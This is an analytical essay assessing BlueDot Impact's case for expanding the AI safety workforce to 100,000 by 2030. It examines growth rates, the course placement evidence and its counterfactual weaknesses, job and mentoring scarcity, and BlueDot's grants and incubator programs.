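# BlueDot Impact's case for a massive expansion of the AI safety talent pipeline

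## What BlueDot claims and how the argument runs

AI safety is the effort to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. The field consists of researchers who try to make AI models behave as their developers intend, policy specialists who design rules for AI companies, and staff who hire, raise money and run programs for both groups. It is small, with estimates of its full-time workforce ranging from about 1,100 to 3,000 people worldwide. Some organisations in the field concentrate on field-building, which means increasing the number or skill of the people in it rather than doing the research or policy work themselves.

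BlueDot Impact is a field-building nonprofit that runs free online courses on AI safety and biosecurity (protection against dangerous pathogens). More recently, it has added grants and in-person programs. BlueDot and its chief executive, Dewi Erwan, argue that far too few people work on making AI safe. In late 2025, BlueDot said the field would need 100,000 full-time workers by 2030. Critics answer that courses already produce more candidates than the field can employ or supervise, and that the real shortage is of jobs, mentors and experienced people.

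According to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, the organisation began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge. Its founders set it up as BlueDot in 2022 and launched a first AI safety course with 400 participants. It trained 900 people in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, and by late 2026 the total had passed 10,000. The staff grew from five to 20 in about a year, and BlueDot plans to reach 50 within twelve months. In 2026 it moved its headquarters from London to San Francisco. In 2024, students spent eight weeks reading and meeting weekly in small groups with a facilitator, then four weeks on a project. Courses now take 25 to 40 hours, either in one intensive week or part-time.

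Most of BlueDot Impact's early money came from Open Philanthropy, then the largest grantmaker in the field. After a first round of support in July 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of £3,867,018 (about $5 million) over two years in August 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation whose giving Open Philanthropy advised, lists a further three-year grant of $25,649,888 in 2025. In a job advertisement later that year, BlueDot credited Open Philanthropy with $35 million, effectively everything it had raised until then. BlueDot has now raised $71 million, and its account of its history does not name the donors of the rest.

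Dewi Erwan, a co-founder of BlueDot, previously ran Effective Altruism Cambridge, according to Hear This Idea's *Dewi Erwan on BlueDot Impact and Scaling High-Impact Organisations* (2022). The group is part of effective altruism, a movement that urges people to choose careers and donations by how much good they do. Erwan also mentors founders and field-builders at MATS, an AI safety fellowship program.

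### From decision-makers to a workforce

In its mid-2024 case for support, a fundraising document covering 2024 to 2026, BlueDot Impact asked for $5 million to train "thousands of the world's most influential decision-makers" over two years. It argued that AI and synthetic biology were moving too fast for the people in charge of them. Governments, it said, struggled to attract able staff and trained them badly, while technology companies attracted the best people and had every incentive to cut corners. BlueDot said its courses would give people in both places the understanding and motivation to act well. It expected to train about 3,000 people in 2024 and 5,000 in 2025, and to cut the cost per student from £1,200 to £550.

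That version of the argument depends little on the job market, because a civil servant who takes a course and returns to her job needs no new post or supervisor. BlueDot most wanted to reach people who already had jobs, but even then it was also interested in career changes, and it gave Anthropic and other employers data on its students to help them find recruits.

By 2025 the emphasis had shifted. BlueDot's staff concluded from OpenAI's December 2024 announcement of its o3 reasoning model that their courses were too narrow for the AI developments ahead. They interviewed more than 50 experts and then published a plan for new courses based on defence in depth, the engineering principle of using several independent safeguards so that if one fails, another still holds. The plan has five layers, with jobs in each.

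| Layer | Purpose | Jobs BlueDot named |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Stop rogue, hostile or unsafe actors from building unacceptably dangerous AI | Treaty negotiators, chip security experts, policy designers |
| Detect | Find out what AI systems can do before they cause harm | Interpretability researchers (who study the inner workings of models), capability evaluators, compliance auditors |
| Constrain | Keep dangerous systems under control | Control engineers, alignment researchers, red-teamers (who attack systems to find their weaknesses) |
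| Withstand | Make society resilient to AI-enabled threats | Biosecurity experts, cybersecurity specialists, crisis responders |
| Adapt | Bring society through the change with broad prosperity | Economists, governance researchers, philosophers |

BlueDot concluded that the field needed "an entire defensive workforce, not a handful of AI safety researchers". It planned for its own specialists to find gaps in the field, recruit and train people to fill them, and place those people in jobs. This talent pipeline would run from first interest to full-time work, and unlike the 2024 plan, it needs employers to hire the people it trains.

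BlueDot Impact gave the number a few months later, in a post about a "startup studio" for founders. It wrote that about 2,000 people worked full-time on AI safety and that this had to rise to 100,000 by 2030 "to prevent worst-case scenarios". The post is undated, but it was very probably written between late October and November 2025, because it mentions the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion commitment, made in late October, and still uses the name Open Philanthropy, which the grantmaker dropped in November. Only two sentences discuss the figures, and BlueDot offers no calculation behind the target. Most of the post is about stockpiling respirators for a pandemic.

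A separate figure of 100,000 appears in BlueDot's recruitment material from the same year. In a July 2025 advertisement for a *(Senior) AI Governance Specialist*, BlueDot said it planned to train about 100,000 people *annually* by 2027, or roughly 300 a day, through Future of AI, a two-hour introductory course open to anyone. Together, those students would spend about as many hours on the subject each year as 100 full-time workers.

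It is unclear whether BlueDot still holds to its target of 100,000 workers. Its strategy post of September 12, 2026, "What we're building at BlueDot", is subtitled "The most important problems still need owners", and BlueDot Impact's *About this blog* sums up the strategy as making sure that those problems in AI safety and biosecurity "have capable owners". On its homepage in November 2026, BlueDot wrote that "only a few thousand people are working to make AI go well" but gave no target. That omission is only weak evidence that BlueDot has abandoned the number. However, the strategy is now framed around problems that need owners rather than a number of workers. Those problems might call for a few hundred unusually able people who each build a team, so the new framing doesn't imply a workforce of any particular size. BlueDot still describes its mission as building "the workforce that protects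 humanity", and Erwan still argues that talent is the bottleneck.

### What growth to 100,000 would take

Going from 2,000 to 100,000 people is a fiftyfold increase. To do this in five years at a steady rate, the field would have to multiply by about 2.19 each year, doubling roughly every ten and a half months. It would have about 4,400 people after one year, then 9,600, 20,900, 45,700 and finally 100,000. More than 54,000 people would have to start in the last year, and at any time over half the field would have less than a year's experience.

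Past growth has been far slower. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), the most detailed public count, estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) do technical work and 500 do policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, for a total of 1,100. An FTE is the work of one full-time person, or of several part-time people whose hours add up to the same amount. McAleese fitted a growth rate of 21% a year to the technical workforce since 2010. His total for 2022 was 400, and rising from 400 to 1,100 in three years means growth of 40% a year, though some of that may reflect a more thorough search the second time.

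| Annual growth | Years from 2,000 to 100,000 | Workforce after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 20.5 | 5,200 |
| 30% | 14.9 | 7,400 |
| 40% | 11.6 | 10,800 |
| 119% | 5 | 100,000 |

If the field grew 21 to 30% a year, it would reach the target in the 2040s, and no earlier than the end of 2040. Even at 40% a year, it would be at about a tenth of the target in 2030.

BlueDot's starting figure of 2,000 is nearly double McAleese's count from a couple of months earlier. The gap is weak evidence of growth, because the two figures use different definitions and BlueDot gives no method for its own. McAleese added up staff at 70 technical and 45 non-technical organisations. He found them through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated each one's size from its website. Readers of the analysis objected in both directions. An academic in technical safety pointed out that many people do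 such work at universities and companies that do not call it AI safety, and thought the undercount was the larger error. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which McAleese had listed at 25 FTEs, thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. The list also counts Apart Research twice, and it puts only 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic and 15 at OpenAI. A looser definition of safety work inside the large AI companies could change the total considerably. McAleese accepted that he was measuring employment at AI safety organisations and using it as a proxy for the field.

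None of this makes the timetable realistic. Starting from 1,100 people instead of 2,000, the field would have to multiply by about 2.5 each year rather than 2.2. Starting from 4,000, it would still have to multiply by 1.9 each year. The headline quotation for the podcast interview that BlueDot Impact released on October 20, 2026, puts the number of people working full-time to make AI go well at "two to three thousand". The path to 100,000 called for about 4,400 by then, after one year of growth. From 3,000, the field would have to multiply by 2.4 in each of the remaining four years.

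### The premises

BlueDot has never set out its case as a formal argument, but its documents rely on five claims:

1. The work of making AI safe is large and varied.
2. Too few people do it.
3. Capable people outside the field could do it.
4. Training moves them into the work.
5. The field can put them to use.

BlueDot gives the most support to its claim that the work is varied. The experts it interviewed disagreed about strategy, with views ranging from central government control of AI training to decentralised development with strong social defences. BlueDot's response was to prepare for all of these approaches, since nobody knows which safeguards will hold. That is a reasonable case for breadth, but it doesn't establish how many people are needed. BlueDot wrote that each layer needs "dozens of specialisations". If dozens means 40, the five layers contain 200 specialisations, and 100,000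 workers would average 500 per specialisation. AI control might need 500 engineers or 5,000, but BlueDot has not published an estimate for it or any other specialisation.

The shortage of people is easy to show in particular areas. In the startup studio post, BlueDot Impact said it knew of fewer than ten people working full-time on protective equipment for pandemics, a problem it thought could cost between $1 billion and $20 billion to solve in North America. *Biosecurity Strategy* (Scharfman and Strahle, 2026), a post on BlueDot's blog, argues that biosecurity as a whole has interventions available but lacks the teams to carry them out. Such evidence is more persuasive than any total for the field because it concerns specific tasks and who is doing them. It also fits the 2026 language of owners better than it fits a target of 100,000.

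BlueDot gives no number of that order, but Hobbhahn (2023) does in *There should be more AI safety orgs*. He reasoned that if solving alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) is about as hard as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program, which employed 130,000 and 400,000 people respectively, then the community must grow by about three orders of magnitude. He labelled the passage speculative. The estimate depends on alignment being that hard, and on the assumption that equally hard problems need equally many people. Much of the Manhattan Project's workforce built and ran enormous factories, which have no obvious counterpart in alignment research.

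BlueDot can point to its own students as evidence that capable outsiders are available. In two months, its AGI Strategy course attracted 15 founders who had each raised at least $1 million for earlier companies. This is good evidence that there are hundreds or thousands of capable outsiders, but not that there are 98,000. BlueDot also cites figures on its graduates' careers to support its claim that training moves people into AI safety work. How strongly those figures support the claim depends on what the same people would have done without a course.

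BlueDot offers the least support for its claim that the field can use the newcomers, and it has itself cast doubt on that claim. In *Announcing incubator week v2*, a 2025 post about a program for founders, it wrote that "training isn't enough" and that the world needs "new organizations, not just more people flowing into existing ones". If existing organisations could absorb everyone the courses prepare, there would be less need for new ones.

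### Which input is scarcest

Suppose that in a given year the field has *C* candidates ready to start, *J* funded posts open to them, and enough experienced staff to supervise *S* newcomers. As a first approximation the number who begin useful work is the smallest of the three:

new workers = min(*C*, *J*, *S*)

Suppose there are 500 candidates, 200 posts and enough supervision for 120 people. Only 120 people can start, even if the number of candidates doubles to 1,000. If supervision expands to cover 300 people, 200 can start, and posts become the limit. Economists call the scarcest input the binding constraint, because only more of that input raises output. The field's absorptive capacity, meaning the number of newcomers it can employ and supervise in a given time, is the smaller of *J* (posts) and *S* (supervision).

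Courses directly affect *C*, the number of people ready to fill posts. Erwan's claim that talent is the bottleneck therefore implies that posts and supervision are more plentiful than people ready to take them up. To meet the 2030 target, all three would have to grow together. The first year alone would require about 2,400 newcomers and as many funded posts, and each person already in the field would have to train 1.2 beginners every year.

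The rule simplifies in ways that matter for BlueDot. It applies separately to each kind of work, so there can be too many junior researchers and too few people able to run an organisation. It covers only the number of people, not their quality, although a larger pool lets employers choose better people for the same number of posts. The three quantities also influence one another over time. A graduate who founds an organisation creates posts, and one who stays for five years can supervise others, so extra candidates now may lead to more posts and supervisors later, provided that enough of them get a first job.

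## Do courses turn students into AI safety workers?

The best evidence that BlueDot's courses move people into AI safety work comes from one early class. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* covers a course that began in January 2022, drew 450 applications and cost about £440 a student. BlueDot offered places to 342 people and estimated from their application forms that 18 of them (5%) already worked on AI safety. In May 2024 it counted 123 of the 342 working roughly full-time on AI safety, which it reports as 37% but is 36%.

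To get the later figure, staff looked through each person's LinkedIn profile, website and blog posts for "signs of AI safety-motivated work". They had also sent out a survey in January 2024. BlueDot Impact doesn't say how many people answered the survey or define the work it was counting. It told donors that the 123 were working in "impactful AI safety roles", which it also didn't define. BlueDot didn't track attendance in 2022, so it can't say how many of the 123 finished the course.

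The missing response rate matters less for the headline number, since most people's jobs are visible online, than for the estimate of how many people owed their new careers to the course, which relied on survey answers. Of the 105 additional workers, 85 had written in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans for entering the field. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan. BlueDot believed that "most of the 20" would not be in the field without the course, but in the same post's conclusion it claimed this of all 20.

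By BlueDot's estimate, the course brought 11 to 20 people into the field who would otherwise have done something else, or 3% to 6% of the class. The true number could be higher, because some of the 85 might have given up or failed to find work without the course. BlueDot doesn't try to count those people. It says only that the course helped the 85 find good roles sooner and do better in them.

Bringing people into the field sooner has some value even if they would have joined anyway. If the course brought each of those 85 people in six months early, it added about 42 years of work, roughly what 20 extra people would do in two years. The six months is only an illustration, because BlueDot doesn't estimate the time saved.

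### The later placement claims

BlueDot's more recent claims cover far more students, with much less published behind them.

| Claim | Students counted | Share | Published method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 123 working on AI safety (2024) | 342 offered places in 2022 | 36% | Online profiles and a survey with no stated response rate |
| About 1,000 in "high-impact jobs" (2025) | About 5,000 trained | 20% | None |
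| "Impactful roles" within six months (November 2026) | Not stated | 25% | None |

For the 2025 claim, BlueDot Impact names three employers but gives no criteria for a high-impact job. Its impact report on 2023 has testimonials and an account of better software and logistics, but no placement figures. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, Thomas-Walters (2026), a professional evaluator new to AI safety, audited 17 programs, including BlueDot. She pointed out that the 25% figure has no definition, denominator or method. Only two of the 17 programs published a response rate for the survey behind their results, and none published a comparison group.

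The shares are also hard to reconcile. If a quarter of graduates find impactful roles within six months, the share among all past students should be about as high, unless earlier students did worse or many have since left those roles. But BlueDot's 2025 totals work out to 20%. The 2026 guide *AI safety fieldbuilding*, from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, credits BlueDot with nearly 1,000 people in full-time AI safety roles out of more than 7,000 students, or about 14%.

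One possible explanation is that "graduates" means only those who finish. Jones (2024) reported in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* that 67% of participants attended the eighth session and 50% completed a project. If BlueDot counted only people who completed projects as graduates, a 25% placement rate would be 12.5% of everyone who started, plus any dropouts who found work.

A thousand people is also a lot for such a small field. McAleese counted 1,100 full-time equivalents worldwide in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, and 80,000 Hours uses that estimate on the same page as its figure for BlueDot. If both figures covered the same workforce, BlueDot's former students would make up almost the entire field. More likely, BlueDot counts jobs that McAleese left out, such as biosecurity posts and safety-related work in governments and ordinary companies. That definition may suit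 BlueDot's purposes, but it means that the thousand can't all be additions to the workforce McAleese measured.

### Why before-and-after figures overstate the effect

The effect of a course is the share of its students who work in AI safety afterwards, minus the share who would have done so anyway. Nobody can observe the second share directly. Anyone who treats the rise from 5% to 36% as the effect of the 2022 course is assuming that the share would otherwise have stayed at 5% for two years.

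That is implausible for a class in which at least 85 people already wanted to enter the field. Thomas-Walters quotes Jamie Bernardi, who helped run the course and later wrote that "people take your course because they're already interested in the topic". Someone motivated enough to spend several hours a week studying AI safety is more likely than most to apply for jobs in it.

Admissions are another source of selection. According to BlueDot Impact's *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, the results of its application process were consistent with facilitators' later picks of the strongest participants. This means that the people admitted had better prospects to begin with than those rejected. The effect was probably mild in 2022, when BlueDot offered places to 76% of applicants, but Thomas-Walters writes that all the programs in her audit now reject a large majority.

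The class of 2022 also entered a growing job market. If growth was steady between McAleese's totals for 2022 and 2025, the field roughly doubled by early 2024. ChatGPT came out ten months after the course began, and 80,000 Hours attributes some of the field's growth to the surge of interest caused by language models. The number of AI safety workers in the class rose almost sevenfold, so the field's growth alone doesn't explain the result. But people who had already applied for an AI safety course were unusually well placed to take the new jobs.

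### What a comparison group could show

The most practical comparison is with applicants who narrowly missed a place. Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity design, in which a program uses its old application scores to compare applicants just above and just below the cut-off. The program would check public profiles to see who was working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. Applicants this close to the cut-off are probably about equally able, so a jump in AI safety employment there would be a fair estimate of the program's effect.

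BlueDot has thousands of students a year, so it might be able to estimate its courses' effect by comparing applicants just above and just below the admission cut-off. Fellowships with 12 to 60 places are too small to do this alone. The estimate would apply to students near the cut-off, and the effect on the strongest students could be larger or smaller. The estimate would also be too low if many rejected applicants studied the same material elsewhere, which is easy to do because more than 100 local groups use BlueDot's curricula.

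Randomly assigning applicants to a course would give clearer evidence of its effect. Animal Advocacy Careers, a nonprofit that helps people find work in animal protection, randomly invited 161 of 321 applicants to its nine-week online course and used the others as a control group. Six months later, the invited group reported more changes to their career plans. The difference was roughly equivalent to an extra two people in ten making small changes to their long-term plans. However, more of the control group had dropped out of the study by then, which could have skewed the comparison. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reanalysed the data and found effects of similar size, but none was statistically significant.

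The same organisation has also tried to adjust its count of job placements for what would have happened without its course. It measures the result in units, each roughly equal to the value of a top candidate appearing "out of nowhere" and taking an average job at an animal advocacy nonprofit. Animal Advocacy Careers (2022) credited its course with five of these units, based partly on interviews with former students who had found such jobs. Interviews can't settle what would have happened otherwise, but the estimate at least tries to count only the jobs that students got because of the course.

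A study of job training in India shows how much a comparison group and a longer follow-up can add. *Measuring what counts*, by the job-training nonprofit Generation, describes how the research firm Mathematica compared Generation's graduates with people from government courses for similar occupations. Within 90 days, 66% of Generation's graduates had found work, against 21% of the comparison group. At 15 months the figures were 44% and 25%, so the gap had shrunk from 45 percentage points to 19. BlueDot's 25% figure has no comparison group, and its follow-up ends at six months.

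Within AI safety, the closest thing to this is Arb Research's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, an outside evaluation of a research program for newcomers. The researchers traced the careers of 101 participants, then judged whether those who did more safety research after the camp would have succeeded without it. The assessment still depends on their judgement, but they hadn't run the program.

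There may be better unpublished evidence on BlueDot. Ryan Kidd, the director of MATS, replied to Thomas-Walters that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) had investigated MATS in detail several times without publishing the results. He expected it had done the same for its other large grantees.

### What a placement costs

At BlueDot's 2024 projection of £550 a student and its 25% placement rate, one placement would take four students and cost £2,200. BlueDot credited the course with up to 20 of the 123 people from its 2022 class who were working in the field, or about one in six. At that ratio, adding one worker would take 24 students and cost about £13,000.

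| Placements that would not have happened anyway | Students per extra worker | Cost per extra worker |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4 | £2,200 |
| One in six | 24 | £13,200 |
| One in eleven | 44 | £24,200 |
| One in twenty | 80 | £44,000 |

The one-in-eleven row follows from 80,000 Hours' assumption that BlueDot's courses made the people who got jobs around 10% more likely to join the field. If 11 people joined and 10 would have done so anyway, the course accounts for one of them. 80,000 Hours uses this assumption, which isn't based on any measurement, to credit BlueDot with nearly 100 careers.

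These costs look low for someone who goes on to do useful work for several years. But the estimates are very rough because they combine a cost projected in 2024, a placement rate from 2026 and a ratio from a class that started in 2022. They also leave out the students' time. At 25 to 40 hours each, 24 students spend 600 to 960 hours on a course, or roughly four to six months of full-time work.

A more serious omission is whom employers would have hired without the course. If an equally good candidate would have taken the job, the course has changed who works in the field without making the field any larger. If that is true of half the extra workers, the cost per worker added to the field rises from £13,000 to £26,000. Finding out would require asking employers, and Thomas-Walters found that none of the 17 programs had published anything on this.

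### The wider case for field-building

Supporters of field-building also make a more general case, often called the multiplier argument. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal (2026) compares a short spell of direct work with spending the same time persuading an equally talented friend to make a career of it. Persuading the friend would nearly double one's lifetime impact, because the friend's career is worth far more than the lost time. Bergal, who makes field-building grants at Coefficient Giving, notes that this depends on how good the direct work would have been and how easily other people can be persuaded.

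The argument can hold even if BlueDot's figures are much too high. In 2022, two staff members spent two weeks assessing applications and one spent three months on logistics, about four months of work in total, not counting curriculum design and the facilitators' hours. If only two students joined the field because of the course and each stayed for two years, the course would still have added four years of work. That would be worthwhile if those two people found something useful to do.

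Bergal cites surveys that her team ran in 2020 and 2023 as evidence that people's careers can be influenced. The 2023 results she gives cover 329 people who worked, or seemed fairly likely to work, on global catastrophic risks, including AI and pandemics. They included staff at AI companies and at technical, policy and field-building organisations, as well as promising people early in their careers. Each listed, without prompting, the four most important influences on their career path, and 60% named at least one program or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. 80,000 Hours gives the figure as "over 60%".

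University groups came first, at 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours itself at 20% and effective altruism conferences at 12%. Only five people, or 2%, named the online version of AGI Safety Fundamentals, the course that BlueDot now runs. This result gives BlueDot little direct support, but it is also weak evidence against the course, because the answers mainly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022, when the course was new. The figure for university groups may also include some of BlueDot's influence, since many of these groups teach its curriculum.

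Bergal acknowledges that her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through field-building organisations, and that people may have had its grantees in mind because they knew who was asking. The sample also contains only people who had entered the field or were likely to, so it can't show how many others joined the same groups and left, or how many respondents would have entered the field anyway. Coefficient Giving, which funds both BlueDot and 80,000 Hours, was also partly evaluating its own grants, including its support for field-building groups.

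Bergal includes several people's career histories alongside the survey, including Ryan Kidd's. He completed the first AI Safety Fundamentals course and now runs MATS, so a count of former students in AI safety jobs would include him. But when he ranked the biggest influences on his career, he put his university's effective altruism group first and didn't mention the course.

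## Are there enough jobs, and can BlueDot help create them?

In 2023, Marius Hobbhahn argued that AI safety was short of jobs rather than candidates. He had recently co-founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and it was receiving many more good applications than it could use. He thought those applicants alone could have staffed several new organisations. He guessed that the field had between two and 20 capable people for every place. The lower figure counted people who could contribute within a month of starting, and the higher one also included those who would need up to six months and decent mentoring. He had no solid method for either figure and acknowledged that having just started an organisation made him biased.

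Hobbhahn wanted funders to back more new organisations, for example by giving groups of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 each to cover a year's salary, computing and office costs. He thought little would be lost even if more than half of the groups failed, because many of their staff would otherwise have found no way to contribute. He thought grants for independent research were a weak substitute, since people with families or established careers would rarely take the risk. He also rejected the view that only a few exceptional people matter, arguing that nobody can reliably identify them beforehand and that they achieve more with a team.

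If Hobbhahn was right, more courses would mainly add to the number of people looking for jobs, while more founders would reduce that number by hiring. BlueDot now tries to supply both courses and founders.

### Applicants and vacancies

In 2026, hiring managers still described getting hundreds of applications for a single job, and one organisation received 670 for a special projects role. One manager routinely found at least 20 candidates in a round who looked ready for the next stage. Others struggled with AI-written applications, or with operations candidates whose work trials didn't match their impressive CVs. Despite the many applications, some posts stayed empty for months.

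The number of applications per job exaggerates the surplus of candidates, because the same people apply many times. Suppose 1,000 people each apply for 50 of 100 jobs. Each job attracts 500 applications on average, but there are only ten people per job. If one in ten of them could do the work, there is one suitable person for each job. Other employers may also be considering the same 20 promising candidates from one round. A better measure would be the number of qualified people still looking for a job after a year.

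Thomas-Walters' audit showed that places on fellowships and other training programs are also scarce. By March 2025 BlueDot was accepting 28% of applicants to its 12-week alignment course and 47% to its governance course, down from 76% for the class of 2022. These rates reflect how many people want to enter the field, but they don't measure how many could do the work.

Experience in other fields doesn't guarantee a job in AI safety. In interviews published in 2026, 13 professionals with an average of 15 years' experience called entering the field their most complicated career move. One went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Several met job interviewers who were still learning to judge skills such as communications and operations, and others suspected that employers cared more about familiarity with the AI safety community than about competence.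 Seven of the career-changers reached a point where continuing felt unsustainable. Most of the interviewees were found through an earlier article about problems in the talent pipeline, so people with bad experiences were probably more likely to come forward.

Even people who succeed can take a long time to find a job. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* advises readers to expect about a year of learning and job hunting. On its podcast, BlueDot (2025) interviewed Ashyana-Jasmine Kachra, an AI ethics and safety manager at Google DeepMind who had received 700 job rejections. Podcasts are less likely to feature people who gave up before finding a job.

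Training more people than the field employs costs those who don't find jobs in it. If four people each take a year off work to prepare and one finds a job, the other three each lose a year's pay. At a salary of $100,000, they lose $300,000 in total, several times the highest estimate above of what BlueDot spends on courses per extra worker. The loss is usually smaller, since many people study alongside a job and some of what they learn is useful elsewhere. But the people who don't find jobs in the field bear it themselves, and it doesn't appear in a course's budget.

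### Starting from a problem

BlueDot Impact advises newcomers to start from a problem they want to solve, "then choose one and get going", rather than organise their search around vacancies. In November 2026 Li-Lian Ang published a post on BlueDot's blog titled "Don't just get a job, solve the problem". *Stop Applying And Get To Work* makes the related argument that applicants spend their effort on looking competent when they could be doing something useful.

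Erwan teaches founders in the same order. The fellows he mentors at MATS first work through scenarios and models of possible threats, then choose one threat and look for a response that suits their skills. Finally, they plan how to recruit a team and raise money.

This advice suits people who have savings or a funder. Someone who picks a neglected problem still has to pay rent, and BlueDot designed its grants partly to help with this. BlueDot's *Grants* describes four kinds of award, and applicants don't need to have taken a course.

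| Grant | Size | Awarded so far | Average | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid | Up to $20,000 | $4.3 million in 1,359 grants | $3,200 | Small projects, events, travel, living costs |
| Career transition | $20,000–$200,000 | $5.3 million in 84 grants | $63,000 | A period of full-time work on entering the field |
| Media | $20,000–$200,000 | $803,000 in 11 grants | $73,000 | Journalism and other coverage of AI and biological risks |
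| Seed | $20,000–$200,000 | $1.5 million in 19 grants | $79,000 | The first 6 to 12 months of a new project or organisation |

The four totals come to $11.9 million, a little under the $12.6 million that BlueDot gives for all its grants.

Rapid grants began as small payments to course participants and facilitators. BlueDot's *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* describes the first 77. Most paid for computing, typically a few hundred dollars at a time, so people could test models or repeat published safety research. Applying now takes about 15 minutes, and BlueDot decides in five days on average. A grant can help someone produce a first piece of work to show an employer, but the average grant of $3,200 is too small to amount to a job.

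A career transition grant is somewhat like a job. BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* asks applicants for evidence of recent work, a budget and milestones, and BlueDot interviews the most promising. Recipients must work on the transition full-time, with no other job, and send weekly updates. They regularly discuss with a BlueDot staff member whether to continue, change or narrow the plan. If they find a full-time job before the grant ends, they return the remaining money. BlueDot generally won't pay for a master's degree or a PhD.

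BlueDot also doesn't require applicants to show that they couldn't make the career move without its money. They can instead show that a grant would let them start sooner or attempt something more ambitious. This is a sensible way to choose good projects, but it means BlueDot can't take credit for all 84 careers.

### Incubator Week

Seed grants are for people who want to start something, and Incubator Week is one way to get a grant. At the first one, in autumn 2025, seven participants from a BlueDot course spent five days in BlueDot's London office. BlueDot backed one company from the group, Exona, with £50,000. Its founders, Daniel Reti and Luca Ambroz, had left jobs as quantitative analysts at Bank of America to help insurers price AI risks. Within about a month, Exona had raised more money and was hiring.

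The program now takes place in San Francisco and is mainly for pairs of potential co-founders. Each pair spends the five days choosing a threat, consulting experts about it and testing possible responses, then pitches to BlueDot for up to $200,000. BlueDot pays all expenses. Participants can find out whether they work well together before either quits their job, so committing to the week is much easier than committing to a new company.

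BlueDot's *Incubator Week* says the program has had 50 participants, who have raised more than $10 million from other funders. BlueDot doesn't break this figure down, so one or two successful companies may account for most of it. It also doesn't say how many organisations are still running or how many people they employ. Those numbers would be more useful for judging whether the program creates jobs, as Exona shows it can.

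### The startup studio and the respirator stockpile

The startup studio, which BlueDot began testing in late 2025, reversed the usual order of an incubator. BlueDot's staff would first study a problem to learn what needed doing, who would pay for it and who could make it happen. They would then recruit founders to solve it, looking for people who had already built successful companies, on the view that "the best predictor of future success is past success".

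BlueDot Impact began with protective equipment for pandemics, imagining an attacker who releases ten pathogens that spread about as easily as COVID-19 and kill a fifth of the people they infect. A lockdown would hold only if food, water and power kept reaching people's homes, and workers in those industries would stay away if they expected to infect their families. By BlueDot's account, the United States had enough N95 masks to protect healthcare workers for 10 to 20 days, and no stockpile for other critical workers. BlueDot favoured reusable rubber respirators, which protect better and cost less over several months because the filter lasts 6 to 12 months.

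In three weeks, BlueDot's staff interviewed more than 50 experts and shared a working document with them for comment. The staff identified the main tasks as designing masks to fit different faces, manufacturing them cheaply and distributing them quickly. They considered funding from government purchases, a company selling pandemic insurance to critical industries, and philanthropy, which they thought was the most likely source. They then began looking for founders with experience in design and manufacturing.

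It is unclear what became of the project. BlueDot planned to publish its analysis next, but it doesn't mention the stockpile in its account of its history. The five Incubator Week projects it describes all concern AI. In October 2026, Scharfman and Strahle still described a lack of biosecurity teams. *10 big projects for reducing bio x-risk* lists stockpiles of protective equipment among projects that need an owner.

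The method looks sound. It takes only three weeks of interviews and gives a founder a much better start than a general appeal to work on biosecurity. But the example also shows that a founder can do little without a buyer. A stockpile would cost at least $1 billion by BlueDot's estimate, most of it for respirators rather than staff. An excellent team could spend years on designs and government meetings without creating a stockpile or many jobs.

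### "Just send people to BlueDot"

In 2025, people who run local AI safety groups debated BlueDot's success. One organiser complained that grantmakers and experienced field-builders kept discouraging new groups by asking, "Why not just send people to BlueDot?" He admired BlueDot but thought the question was harmful. BlueDot turned away some good applicants, and anyone who missed a deadline for its longer courses might wait months for the next one.

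His best argument was that local groups can grow into new organizations. A student group at the École normale supérieure in Paris became EffiSciences, which went on to create the training program ML4Good and the AI safety centre CeSIA. A Swiss group became the research fellowship Pivotal, and BlueDot itself grew out of a group in Cambridge. Running a group also gives people practice at managing before they attempt something harder. He picked these successes from memory and didn't count the groups that folded, but they show that volunteers running an introductory course can end up as employers.

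Erwan replied that he agreed with much of this. He thought it was a mistake to avoid a project because someone else was already doing it, and described BlueDot as "still a tiny 6-person team doing a very specific narrow thing". He would welcome a rival, as Adidas had Puma, because competition would make BlueDot better. He advised people to look for problems in the talent pipeline and start fixing them without waiting for permission.

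A researcher in the same discussion doubted that mentors and managers were the main shortage and thought the field was "mainly bottlenecked by funding". The organiser conceded that this might be right. He said small grants for untested ideas had been fairly easy to get, but projects tended to run out of support once they needed more than $100,000, unless Open Philanthropy funded them. BlueDot, by contrast, wrote in *The Bridge*, an outline for a career-grant program, that the biggest bottleneck "isn't ideas or funding" but getting the right people to commit fully.

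An experienced professional with a good salary may need persuading, while a small group that has already left other work may need only money. By 2026 field-builders were talking about a large amount of new funding, which weakens the claim that funding is the main shortage, though the money may not reach small projects.

### From a grant to a lasting job

A career transition grant creates a temporary job. At $100,000 a year, the average grant of $63,000 lasts seven and a half months, after which the recipient has to find an employer, get another grant or start an organisation. As with courses, the field grows only if she doesn't displace an equally good candidate. Similarly, some people move from one fellowship to the next because they can't find permanent work.

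The grants could still be worth making. The $5.3 million awarded so far would cover 53 years of work at $100,000 a year, and some of that work may be valuable in itself. Time free of other commitments can also change the course of a career. Coefficient Giving, which runs its own career grants, supported Alexandra Souly, a Microsoft software engineer who had taken a BlueDot course, so she could leave her job and retrain. But BlueDot doesn't say how many of its 84 grant recipients have found lasting work. Checking how many had jobs a year after their grants ended would show whether the grants lead to jobs or mostly delay the job search.

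Seed grants are the part of the program most likely to create jobs, but they account for only about an eighth of the money. The average grant of $79,000 can't employ two founders for a year, so a new organisation must find a larger funder within months. It has to do this at about the size where the organiser of local groups saw projects fail.

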